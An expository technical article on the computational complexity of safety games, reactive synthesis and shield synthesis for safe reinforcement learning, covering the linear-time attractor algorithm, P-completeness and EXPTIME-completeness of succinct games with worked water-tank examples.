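# Complexity lower bounds for reactive synthesis, safety games and shield synthesis

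## What has to be computed to build a shield?

A shield is a runtime component that allows a system to take only actions after which it can still stay safe forever, whatever its environment does. Engineers compute the shield before the system runs by solving a two-player game between the system and its environment. This is a form of reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller that meets a specification however its environment behaves. The computation can take a very long time, and complexity theory provides lower bounds on the time any possible algorithm needs.

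Much of the current work on shields concerns reinforcement learning. At each step, a program called an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for picking actions that earns as much reward as possible. During training the agent has to try actions whose effects it does not know, and some of them do damage. A designer can penalise harmful actions, but as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalties do not guarantee safety, even after training. A shield guarantees safety if its model of the environment is correct. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. To build either kind, a designer must first compute the safe actions in every state.

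### Why a shield has to look ahead

A shield must block actions that make a later accident unavoidable, as well as those that cause one at the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper's worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

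Suppose the level is 97 litres and the controller opened the valve one second ago. The valve must stay open for two more seconds, because closing it early would break the rule about wear. In that time 4 litres may flow in and none may flow out, which would make the tank overflow. The current state is safe, but the controller can no longer guarantee that the next ones will be. For this reason the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. From 93, three seconds at 2 litres per second bring the level to 99, the last whole litre below the limit. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

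Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force an accident from it, whatever the agent does. Finding the dangerous states takes most of the computation needed to build a shield, because it requires considering every possible future of the system, not just the next step.

### From a specification to a table of actions

The designer starts with a specification, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements on infinite runs. Besides the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators that refer to time:

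- X p: p holds at the next step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then.

In this notation the limits on the water level are G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). Half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that whenever an open valve closes at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. Finkbeiner (2016), in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, uses a different kind of requirement to specify an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource such as a communication bus among several clients. The formula G(request → F grant) demands that a grant eventually follow every request. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, since the grant may still come. The tank formulas are safety properties: every violation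 of them is already certain after finitely many steps. Shields normally enforce properties of this type.

A translation procedure turns a safety property into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule. The automaton is the shield's memory. For the valve rule, it must record the current setting and how long ago the setting changed.

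Building a shield also requires a model of the environment, which specifies what the environment may do after each action. The model must be finite and also conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment could do. It can omit details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature and the destination for a delivery drone that must avoid buildings. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that how hard the shield is to compute depends on the specification and this reduced model, so the learning agent can be arbitrarily complex. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe producing the model as one of the main obstacles to wider use of shields.

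The designer's software then combines the automaton and the model into one game, called the product. Each product state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. For the water tank, the product has 602 states. A product state is unsafe if the automaton has reached its error state while the environment has so far behaved as the model allows. If the environment ever does something the model excludes, the controller wins by convention, because the guarantee no longer applies.

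Solving the game yields the winning region, the set W of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. (The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states.) From W the table of actions follows almost at once. If the game is in state g, the latest observation is l, and action a would lead to the state δ(g, l, a), then the shield permits exactly the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

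Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this table permits at least one action in every state of W, so the agent never gets stuck. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if it leads to a state from which an environment consistent with the model could cause a violation. If the starting state lies outside W, no shield exists, and the designer has to weaken the requirement or justify a less pessimistic model.

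Pranger and Könighofer's tool TempestPy does this work once, before training, and stores the results. At each training step, a small piece of code translates the agent's observation into a state of the model and looks up the permitted actions. TempestPy also handles chance, permitting an action if the probability of a later accident stays under a threshold. Here too, the lookup takes little computation at run time, but the computation beforehand may be enormous.

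### Safety games, strategies and realizability

Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018), in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, give the standard definitions. A game graph has a finite set S of states and a set of moves between them, with at least one move out of every state. In some states the controller chooses the next move, and in all others the environment does. A play is an infinite path through the graph. A strategy for the controller is a function that takes the path so far, ending in one of the controller's states, and returns the next state. In a safety game some states are safe, and the controller wins a play if every state on it is safe. The winning region is then

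W = { s : some controller strategy keeps every play from s safe, against all environment strategies }.

The controller must choose a single strategy that works against every opponent, before it knows which opponent it will face.

If the controller can win a safety game, it can win with a memoryless strategy, one that depends only on the current state. A table is therefore enough for a shield, because the automaton has already stored in the product state whatever part of the past matters to the specification.

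Definitions differ on who moves first in each round. In the games of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment supplies an observation and the controller answers with an action. In those of Könighofer and colleagues, the agent moves first. For example, a drone chooses to fly north, and the wind then determines which of two cells it ends up in. The order can change who wins, since the player who moves second knows more, but it hardly changes the amount of computation. Both versions fit the definition above if each round becomes two consecutive states, which multiplies the number of states by roughly the number of choices open to the first player.

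Many synthesis problems are given as a formula rather than a graph. The formula describes inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. Realizability is the problem of deciding whether some controller satisfies the formula for every sequence of inputs. This is stricter than satisfiability, which requires only that at least one run satisfy the formula. *The Synthesis Problem* (Montanari, 2017) gives the example of requiring the output at time t to equal the input at time 2t. Many runs meet this requirement, but a controller would have to know future inputs to guarantee it.

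Lower bounds usually concern the yes-or-no question of whether the starting state is in the winning region, but they also apply to building shields. Once the region has been computed, this question can be answered by checking whether the region contains the starting state, so computing the region cannot be substantially easier than answering the question.

### Church's problem

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, at a summer institute on symbolic logic at Cornell University, and the written version, *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*, appeared in 1960. The problem starts with "a requirement which a circuit is to satisfy" (Church, quoted in Thomas (2008), *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*), expressed in a suitable logic. The task is to find a finite-memory circuit that turns an endless stream of input bits into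 an endless stream of output bits, one bit at a time, so that the two streams together always meet the requirement.

A small instance from Montanari requires the output to be 1 whenever the input is 1, never to have two 0s in a row, and to contain infinitely many 0s if the input does. A circuit can satisfy all three conditions by outputting 1 when the input is 1 or its previous output was 0, and outputting 0 otherwise.

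Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 with an algorithm that treats it as a game between circuit and environment. The algorithm translates requirements from a logic called S1S into automata. This translation has nonelementary complexity, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. As Finkbeiner recalls, Larry Stockmeyer concluded in his 1974 thesis that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

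LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977, lowered the complexity of the problem. The first attempts at synthesis from temporal logic assumed a cooperative environment, so they only had to check satisfiability. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, studied the hostile environment that synthesis has to deal with and proved the problem 2EXPTIME-complete. That is far below nonelementary, but according to Bloem and colleagues it was still discouraging enough that little happened until about 2005. Shields came out of the revival that followed. Researchers first proposed them in 2015 as an attachment to finished reactive systems, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents two years later.

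### Complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve within some limit on time or memory. The limit depends on N, the length of the input.

- P: time bounded by a polynomial in N, such as N² or N³.
- NP: for every "yes" answer there is a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: memory bounded by a polynomial in N, with no limit on time.
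- EXPTIME: time bounded by 2 to the power of a polynomial in N.
- 2EXPTIME: time bounded by 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial in N.

For N = 10, N² is 100, 2^N is 1,024, and 2^(2^N) has 309 digits. Each class on the list contains the ones above it. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that some problems in EXPTIME are not in P and that some in 2EXPTIME are not in EXPTIME. It does not show where NP and PSPACE fall between P and EXPTIME.

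A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for B then gives one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. A problem complete for EXPTIME therefore cannot be in P, because then all of EXPTIME would be in P, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. Translating an LTL formula into a game is not a reduction in this sense, because the game may be vastly longer than the formula.

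### Three measures of size

The letter N hides a choice. The same game can reach an algorithm in several forms, and the forms differ enormously in length.

| What the input contains | Measure of size | Worst-case time to decide who wins |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit graph: every state and every move | Number of moves | Linear |
| A succinct game: state variables and rules for updating them | Number of variables | Exponential |
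| An LTL formula over inputs and outputs | Length of the formula | Doubly exponential |

A game with n true-or-false (Boolean) variables can have 2^n states. Ten variables are enough for the 602 states of the water tank, and twenty are enough for about a million. The billions of states that Könighofer and colleagues report for the most advanced methods correspond to little more than thirty variables. The growth is even steeper with LTL formulas. Finkbeiner describes a translation that turns a formula into an automaton of exponential size, and then into a deterministic automaton (with exactly one next state for each input and output) of doubly exponential size.

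Könighofer and colleagues write that the dangerous states take linear time to compute, and Bloem and colleagues put LTL synthesis in 2EXPTIME. Both are right, because when a graph is exponentially larger than its description, linear time in the graph is exponential time in the description. This only accounts for the running time of one method, which writes out the graph and then solves it. A lower bound must hold for every algorithm, including those that never write out the graph.

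### What a worst-case bound means

An algorithm's worst-case running time, as a function of N, is the longest time it takes on any input of length N. A lower bound concerns the whole family of inputs. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so for some constant c > 0, every correct algorithm for it needs at least 2^(2^(N^c)) steps on infinitely many formulas.

A worst-case lower bound implies nothing about any one formula. No single game can be hard in this sense, because some program just prints its solution, such as the finished table for the water tank. A family that is hard in the worst case may also contain any number of easy formulas. For example, if the controller sets all the p's in G p₁ ∧ G p₂ ∧ … ∧ G pₙ, it wins by keeping them all true, however long the formula is. Constants matter too. A running time of 2^(N/1000) steps is exponential, but at N = 1,000 it is only two steps.

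The bound does rule out a tool that is fast on every specification its users might write. A synthesis tool must either restrict the specifications it accepts or be too slow to be useful on some of them.

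## How fast can a safety game be solved once its graph is written out?

If the input lists every state and every move of a safety game, a single processor can solve the game in time proportional to the number of moves. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It finds the states from which the environment can force the game into an unsafe state in one move, then in two, and continues until it finds no new states. The remaining states form the winning region W.

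Let U be the set of unsafe states. Set A₀ = U and, for each i,

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ { environment states with at least one move into Aᵢ } ∪ { controller states with all their moves into Aᵢ }.

Starting from the set U of unsafe states, each pass adds every environment state with at least one move into the current set and every controller state whose moves all lead into it. After i passes, the resulting set Aᵢ contains the states from which the environment can force the play into U within i moves. In a game with n states, the sets stop growing after at most n passes. The final set A, called the environment's attractor to U, contains every state from which the environment can force the play into U. The controller loses from every state in A and wins from every other state.

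### A tank with three, four or five safe levels

This example uses a much simpler tank than the one with the slow valve. In each round the controller adds 0 or 3 units of water, and then the environment removes 1 or 2. Only the level at the end of the round has to be safe.

Suppose the safe levels are 1 to 3. At level 2, if the controller adds nothing, the environment can bring the level down to 0. If the controller adds 3, the environment can leave it at 4. Level 2 is therefore lost, even though it is a safe level. At level 1 the controller has to add 3, which leaves 2 or 3, and at level 3 it has to add nothing, which leaves 1 or 2. Both actions keep the level safe for the next round, but in both cases the environment can bring it to 2. Levels 1 and 3 are therefore lost too, so no shield exists for this tank.

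A slightly larger tank can be shielded:

| Safe levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | lost | lost | lost | unsafe | unsafe |
| 1 to 4 | add 3 | add 3 | add 0 | add 0 | unsafe |
| 1 to 5 | add 3 | add 3 | add 0 or 3 | add 0 | add 0 |

With four safe levels, every level is winning, but the shield permits only one action at each, so a learning agent would have nothing to decide. With five safe levels, the agent has a choice at level 3.

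### One counter per controller state

Computing each Aᵢ₊₁ from scratch repeats work. With n states and m moves, this naive method may take n passes over all m moves, so *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives its running time as n · m steps, up to a constant factor. For a million states and ten million moves, that is ten trillion steps. The standard algorithm avoids the repetition by keeping a count of each controller state's moves that it has not yet found to be losing.

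```
for each state s:
    lost[s] := false
    pred[s] := list of all states with a move to s
for each controller state s:
    count[s] := number of moves out of s
for each unsafe state s:
    lost[s] := true; put s in the queue

while the queue is not empty:
    take a state t from the queue
    for each s in pred[t] with lost[s] = false:
        if s is a controller state:
            count[s] := count[s] - 1
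        if s is an environment state or count[s] = 0:
            lost[s] := true; put s in the queue

return W = all states s with lost[s] = false
```

For the tank with safe levels 1 to 3, the graph has ten states. The controller moves at three of them, one for each safe level. The environment moves at six, one for each amount of water (1 to 6) the tank can hold after the controller acts. The tenth state is unsafe and represents every level outside the safe range.

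All three counters start at 2. The algorithm first takes the unsafe state off the queue and marks the amounts 1, 2, 5 and 6 as lost, because from each of them the environment can take the level out of range. The controller can produce only the amounts 2 and 5 from level 2, so the counter there falls to 0 and level 2 is lost. The counters of levels 1 and 3 fall to 1. The algorithm then marks the amounts 3 and 4 as lost, because the environment can reach level 2 from them, and the counters of levels 1 and 3 fall to 0.

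If the safe levels are 1 to 4, the algorithm stops with every counter at 1. If they are 1 to 5, the counter of level 3 stays at 2. The final counter of a winning controller state equals the number of moves the shield permits there.

### Why the algorithm is correct and linear

The algorithm marks a state as lost only if the environment can win from it. A marked environment state outside U has a move to a state that the algorithm marked earlier. A marked controller state outside U has a counter of 0, so all its moves lead to states marked earlier. Either way, the environment can ensure that the next state was marked earlier than the current one. Since only finitely many states are marked, the play eventually reaches U.

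Conversely, the controller wins from every unmarked state. An unmarked environment state has no move to a marked state, because the algorithm would have marked the environment state when it took that successor from the queue. An unmarked controller state has a positive counter, so it has at least one move to an unmarked state. If the controller always picks such a move, the play never leaves the unmarked states, and none of them is unsafe. Grädel (2016), in *Logic and Games*, calls such a set a trap for the environment.

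The setup goes through the states and moves once. After that, a state enters the queue only when the algorithm marks it, which happens at most once per state. When a state t leaves the queue, the algorithm does a fixed amount of work on each move into t. Every move ends in exactly one state, so the algorithm handles each move at most once after the setup. The total running time is therefore at most a constant times n + m. Since every state has at least one move out of it, n is no larger than m, so the time is at most a constant times m, written O(m). In the example with ten million moves, the algorithm takes a small multiple of ten million steps instead of ten trillion.

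A running time that is linear in the number of moves can still be quadratic in the number of states, because a graph with n states can have up to n² moves, as *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) notes. But the search itself is often faster than the bound suggests. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes a version of the search whose counters start at 0 and count upwards, and which examines only the moves that lead into the attractor. This helps when the controller wins from most states, as in the 602-state game of Alshiekh and colleagues. Building the lists of predecessors still takes a pass over the whole graph.

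### The most permissive shield

The shield permits every move that stays in W. Any other shield that guarantees safety from the same states permits only some of these moves, because a move that leaves W leads to a lost state, from which the environment can force an accident whatever the controller does. The shield is therefore the most permissive one, a property that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimal interference.

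The argument also covers shields that remember the whole history of the play. Whether t is lost depends only on t, not on the path to it, so memory cannot make any further action safe. The argument does not extend to a controller that must eventually reach a goal, because a shield that permitted every move from which the goal remained attainable would let the controller put it off forever.

The winning region does not determine which safe action a post-shield should substitute for an unsafe one. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses this freedom to build a shield for several agents that changes the actions of as few of them as possible. In the paper's example, two agents occupy neighbouring cells, and one chooses to stay while the other chooses to move into the first agent's cell. The shield makes the second agent stay too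 and leaves the first agent's choice unchanged.

### Every move may have to be read

No algorithm can improve on linear time by more than a constant factor. The controller wins a game in which the environment makes all the moves and can reach every safe state from the start, but has no move from a safe state to the single unsafe one. The input lists the moves out of each state.

Now suppose an algorithm gives the right answer without reading one of the moves out of some safe state s. If we change that move to lead to the unsafe state, the environment can still reach s, since a shortest path to s never uses a move out of s, and from there it can reach the unsafe state. The controller now loses, but the algorithm reads the same data and gives the same answer, which is now wrong. A correct algorithm must therefore read every move out of every safe state in such a game.

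This lower bound is unconditional, meaning that it depends on no unproved conjecture. It applies only when the graph itself is the input.

### Would more processors help?

Reading a million moves takes a million steps on one processor, but many processors can share the reading. The class NC contains the problems that can be solved this way in time polynomial in log N with polynomially many processors, where N is the size of the input, as Aaronson (2026) describes it in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*. For N equal to a million, log₂ N is about 20 and its square is about 400.

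*Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) uses sorting as an example of parallel speedup. With N² processors, a machine can compare all pairs of N items at once and then compute each item's rank in about log N steps.

Safety games probably have no efficient parallel algorithm, because they are P-complete. P-completeness requires a reduction that is itself easy to run in parallel, such as one that needs only logarithmic memory. If the reduction could take polynomial time, it could solve the problem itself, and almost every problem in P would count as complete.

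The proof starts from the circuit value problem, which is to decide whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs true for given input values. Richard Ladner proved this problem P-complete, and Greenlaw and colleagues give the argument in full. A Turing machine, a simple model computer that works on a tape of cells, uses at most T + 1 cells in T steps. A cell's contents after a step depend only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, so a small fixed circuit can compute them. A grid of about T² copies of this circuit reproduces the computation, and its output is true exactly when the machine's answer is yes.

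The next step removes the NOT gates. For every gate g, the new circuit also contains a gate g′ with the opposite value. If g is a ∧ b, then g′ is a′ ∨ b′, and if g is a ∨ b, then g′ is a′ ∧ b′. If g is ¬a, the new circuit uses a′ for g and a for g′. The reduction supplies the circuit's inputs together with their negations.

The circuit then becomes a game as follows:

- Each gate and each input is a state, and the play starts at the output gate.
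- The controller moves at OR gates and the environment at AND gates. A move leads from a gate to one of the gates or inputs that feed it.
- An input with the value true is safe, and an input with the value false is unsafe. The play stays at an input once it arrives there.

The controller wins from a state exactly when that state's value is true. This holds for the inputs by construction, and it follows for the gates by induction from the inputs up to the output. At an OR gate the controller chooses the move, so it can move to a true value if the gate is true and has only false ones to choose from otherwise. At an AND gate the environment chooses, so it can move to a false value if the gate is false and has only true ones to choose from otherwise.

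In the game for the circuit (x ∨ y) ∧ z, with x and z true and y false, the environment can move to z, which is safe, or to the OR gate, where the controller moves to x. If z were false, the environment would move there and win. In any such game, the attractor algorithm marks exactly the false gates and inputs, so it evaluates the circuit.

Each gate translates into a state and its moves independently of the other gates, so the reduction has to store little more than its position in the circuit, and logarithmic memory is enough. Grädel reaches the same result through Horn formulas, which are sets of rules of the form "if p₁ and … and pₖ, then q". The rules for marking states have this form. For example, if all successors of a controller state are lost, then the state is lost too. Games and Horn formulas can be translated into each other in linear time, so a fast program for either problem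 gives a fast program for the other. Grädel adds that the games remain P-complete when the two players strictly alternate, as they do in the games used to synthesize shields.

If safety games were in NC, P would equal NC. Greenlaw and colleagues believe that the two classes differ, but their evidence is not a proof. The best general methods they report for parallelizing a computation cut T steps to about T/log T or √T, depending on the type of parallel machine, and need an exponential number of processors.

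Long failure to find a fast parallel algorithm for a problem is weak evidence that none exists. Aaronson reports that in June 2026 five researchers placed bipartite matching in NC, after attempts going back to the 1980s. Bipartite matching is the problem of pairing off the members of two groups who are willing to be paired. Nobody had shown it to be P-complete, whereas solving safety games is P-complete, so placing safety games in NC would place all of P in NC.

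The difficulty comes from having two players. If the controller never had a choice, the attractor would be the set of states from which some path leads to U, and finding paths in a graph is in NC.

P-completeness still allows more modest gains from parallel hardware. Many processors can share the work of each pass, so the time depends mainly on the number of passes, which is the largest number of moves the environment may need to force an accident. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, only the three-second rule for the valve can make an accident unavoidable, so a few passes are enough. If the environment needs a million moves to force an accident from some state, this method takes a million passes, regardless of the number of processors.

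## Why do more state variables make the problem exponentially harder?

The linear-time algorithm needs the whole graph as its input, but designers usually describe a game by its state variables. Each additional Boolean variable doubles the number of possible states:

| Boolean variables | Possible states | Memory at one bit per state | Time at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 131 kilobytes | 1 millisecond |
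| 50 | about 10^15 | 141 terabytes | 13 days |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^29 bytes | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

### A game written as a circuit

*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes such games by circuits with three kinds of Boolean variable. Latches store the state, the environment sets the uncontrollable inputs, and the controller sets the controllable inputs. All latches start at 0. In each round the environment sets its inputs, the controller responds, and each latch then takes a new value given by its own Boolean function of the current latches and inputs. One latch records errors and stays on once it is on. The controller wins if this latch never turns on.

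A state q of this game is one assignment of values to the latches. Write δ(q, u, c) for the state that follows q when the environment chooses u and the controller chooses c. One pass of the attractor algorithm adds to the current set A the states

{ q : for some u, every c gives δ(q, u, c) ∈ A }.

With v latches and k inputs, the game has 2^v states and at most 2^(v+k) combinations of state and inputs. An algorithm can write out the game graph and solve it in about 2^(v+k) steps, multiplied by the time needed to evaluate the circuit, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

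An algorithm might be able to reason about the circuit without visiting most of the states. The argument that it must read every move no longer applies, because the input is now the circuit, which is short. Some games with many states are also easy to solve. In one family of test cases that Brenguier and colleagues used, the environment can increment a counter, and the controller has to reset it at the right moment. The winning strategy is simple, even though the number of reachable states is enormous.

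No algorithm can find such a shortcut for every circuit, because succinct safety games are EXPTIME-complete. For this result, Brenguier and colleagues cite a 1986 note by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on succinct graphs. A more direct proof uses alternating Turing machines.

### How two players can check an exponentially long computation

An alternating Turing machine may have several possible next steps. It accepts from an existential state if at least one of them leads to acceptance, and from a universal state if all of them do. The computation is a game in which one player chooses the steps in existential states and tries to reach acceptance, while an opponent chooses the steps in universal states. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in *Alternation* (1981) that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

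Half of this theorem follows from the attractor algorithm. A machine with S tape cells has at most exponentially many configurations in S, each consisting of the tape contents, the head position and the machine's state. An ordinary computer can list them and use the algorithm to work out which ones lead to acceptance.

The other half is more surprising, because two players with little memory must settle the outcome of an exponentially long computation. An ordinary machine's run of T steps can be written as a table whose row t shows the tape after t steps. Each row also contains the machine's state as an extra symbol, just before the cell that the head is reading. The symbol at position j of row t then depends only on the symbols at positions j−1, j, j+1 and j+2 of row t−1.

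A claimant says that the machine accepts, and a challenger doubts it:

1. The claimant names a row t and a position j where the accepting state supposedly appears.
2. The claimant names the four symbols in row t−1 that produce the claimed symbol.
3. The challenger picks one of the four, and the claimant has to defend it in the same way.
4. After t rounds the claim concerns row 0, which contains the input, so the players can check it directly.

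If the machine accepts, the claimant can win by naming true symbols every time. If it does not accept, the first claim is false. Whenever a claim is false, at least one of the four symbols named to support it must also be false, because four true symbols would produce the true symbol instead of the claimed one. The challenger can therefore pick a false symbol every time, until the check in row 0 shows that the claim is false.

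The players need to remember only t, j and a few symbols. If T is 2^100, the numbers t and j take about 100 bits each, even though the table has about 2^200 entries.

### From an alternating machine to a safety game

Let M be an alternating machine that uses at most S tape cells on an input x, where S is polynomial in the length of x. A program can turn M and x into a circuit for a safety game that the controller wins exactly when M accepts x. The latches store:

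- the symbol in each of the S cells;
- the position of the head;
- the state of the machine;
- a step counter that can count past the number of configurations;
- the error bit.

For a machine with 4 symbols, 8 states and 30 cells, the tape takes 60 bits, the head position 5 and the machine state 3. There are fewer than 2^68 configurations, so 68 bits are enough for the counter. With the error bit, the game has 137 latches.

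In the first round, when the counter is 0, the circuit writes x on the tape and puts M in its initial state. Each later round simulates one step. The controller's inputs select the step in existential states, and the environment's inputs select it in universal states. If the selected number matches no allowed step, the circuit takes the first allowed one, so neither player can make an illegal move. The circuit then updates the tape, the head and M's state, and adds 1 to the counter. When M accepts, the circuit stops changing its latches, so the controller is safe forever. The error latch turns on if M rejects, the head leaves the S cells or the counter overflows.

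If M accepts x, the existential player has a strategy that reaches acceptance without repeating a configuration, so the controller can follow it and reach acceptance before the counter overflows. If M does not accept x, the universal player has a strategy that prevents acceptance forever. When the environment follows that strategy, the play ends in rejection or overflow.

The counter is necessary because the controller wins a safety game by avoiding errors, whereas M accepts only if it reaches an accepting state. Without the counter, the controller could win by making M loop forever. Chandra and colleagues build the same counter into the alternating machine so that every computation halts.

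Another version of the reduction needs no counter. The environment makes the existential choices, the controller makes the universal ones, and accepting configurations are unsafe. The controller wins exactly when M does not accept. This also proves EXPTIME-hardness, since reversing the answers of an exponential-time algorithm gives another exponential-time algorithm.

The circuit's rules are short. For example, cell i changes only if the head is at i, and its new symbol depends on the old one, the machine's state and the players' choices. The circuit's size is polynomial in S, and a program can write it in polynomial time. Every problem in EXPTIME therefore reduces to solving succinct safety games, and by the time hierarchy theorem no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all such games.

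The reduction can turn a computation of 2^n steps on an input of length n into a game whose number of latches, v, is at most a constant times n. So for some constant ε > 0, every algorithm needs more than 2^(εv) steps on infinitely many games. Better algorithms may reduce the constant in the exponent, but none can solve every game in, say, 2^(√v) steps.

### The same result from succinct graphs

*A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) explains how Papadimitriou and Yannakakis reached similar hardness results by another route. The survey uses the term "projection" for a reduction in which a program can quickly compute any single bit of the output from a small part of the input. If a projection reduces problem A to problem B, then the version of A whose inputs are circuits reduces in polynomial time to the corresponding version of B. Many NP-complete problems therefore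 become NEXP-complete when their inputs are circuits. NEXP is the class of problems with certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

The proof that explicit safety games are P-complete is just as local. It uses a grid of small circuits, and a short program can compute from a gate's coordinates its type and which gates feed it. Even if the computation takes exponentially many steps, the coordinates have only polynomially many bits, so a small circuit describes the whole game. These coordinates correspond to the numbers t and j that the claimant and challenger must remember.

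Even simple questions about a graph become harder when a circuit describes it. Galperin and Wigderson, in *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983), could find no "nontrivial" problem that remained solvable in polynomial time. Deciding whether the graph has an edge is NP-hard, because it means deciding whether some input makes the circuit output true. Gamard, Goubault-Larrecq and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs*, proved NP-hardness or coNP-hardness for a broad class of properties expressible as logical formulas.

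But a short description does not always make a problem exponentially harder. The dominating set problem asks for a small set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. According to the survey, this problem is NEXP-complete if a circuit describes the graph, but complete for PP, a class inside PSPACE, if the description is an OR of ANDs. Such formulas are too limited to encode the hardest graphs.

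### Simple rules are enough

Hard safety games do not need complicated rules. In *Provably Difficult Combinatorial Games* (1979), Stockmeyer and Chandra introduced six games, G1 to G6, and proved them EXPTIME-complete. Chung (2026), in *Complexity of Unbounded Boolean Formula Games*, restates their rules in a common form. In G6 each player owns a set of Boolean variables and may flip one of them per turn or pass. Player I wins if a given formula is true after one of Player I's moves, and Player II wins by preventing this forever. G6 is therefore a safety game with Player II as the controller. Its update rules are trivial, and all the difficulty comes from the formula that defines the unsafe states. Chung notes that researchers have used games of this family to prove EXPTIME-hardness for checkers, chess and Go. (These results concern boards of arbitrary size.)

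*On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) uses G4 to study a language close to the one engineers use with the verification tool MOCHA. ATL is a logic for statements such as "agents 1 and 2 can ensure that the system never fails". Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time if the input lists every state and the number of agents is fixed, but it is EXPTIME-complete if the input consists of variables and update rules. It remains EXPTIME-complete even with only three program modules (two for the players and one that tracks whose turn it is) and commands that each change at most one variable.

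The reduction can use the same machine every time. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) reduces the halting problem for all polynomial-space alternating machines to the halting problem for a single universal machine, so only the starting tape and the amount of blank space vary.

### What the opponent adds

Ordinary verification checks whether a finished system can ever reach an unsafe state. The same kind of circuit describes the system, but it has no controllable inputs because the controller is already fixed. This problem, called invariant checking, is PSPACE-complete.

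An algorithm due to Savitch decides reachability in polynomial memory. It checks whether a path of at most 2^k steps leads from state a to state b by trying every state m as the midpoint. For each m, it checks for a path of at most 2^(k−1) steps from a to m, then reuses the same memory to check for one from m to b. With 100 latches, the recursion is 100 levels deep and stores about 100 bits per level, so it needs little more than a kilobyte. Storing one bit for each state would take 1.6 × 10^29 bytes. But the algorithm keeps no intermediate results, so it may run far longer than a search through the whole graph.

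The problem is PSPACE-hard even if the environment has no choices. Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), describe deterministic computations with linear memory as games in which each position allows at most one move. If latches encode a machine running such a computation, as in the reduction above, the system becomes unsafe exactly when the machine accepts.

Savitch's method does not extend to games, because a strategy has no single midpoint. The state after half the rounds depends on the opponent's choices, and the strategy must work against all of them. Its plays form a tree that can branch at every round and may be exponentially deep. The attractor algorithm records the losing states instead of exploring this tree, but that can take exponential memory. If an algorithm could solve every succinct safety game with polynomial memory, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME.

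If the game lasts only polynomially many rounds, polynomial memory is enough to solve it, because a recursive search can explore the game tree one branch at a time. Van der Hoek and colleagues found the same drop in complexity for the fragment of ATL whose only temporal operator is "next". The truth of a formula in this fragment depends on at most as many future steps as the formula's length, and checking it is PSPACE-complete.

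The table gives the complexity of deciding whether an accident will happen, whether one can happen and, with two players, whether the environment can force one. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| Who has choices | Polynomially many rounds | No limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | P | PSPACE |
| The environment | NP | PSPACE |
| Both players | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

All known algorithms for invariant checking also take exponential time in the worst case. But the hierarchy theorem gives an exponential lower bound for games and not for invariant checking, because it does not separate PSPACE from P.

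### Which restrictions make the games easier?

A game is easier if the environment can force an accident from the starting state within a small number of rounds, r, or not at all. With k input bits per round, a search then has to examine at most 2^(kr) plays, however many latches the circuit has. For four input bits and three rounds, that is 4,096 plays. But the designer has to know r in advance, and in the hard games r is exponential in the number of latches.

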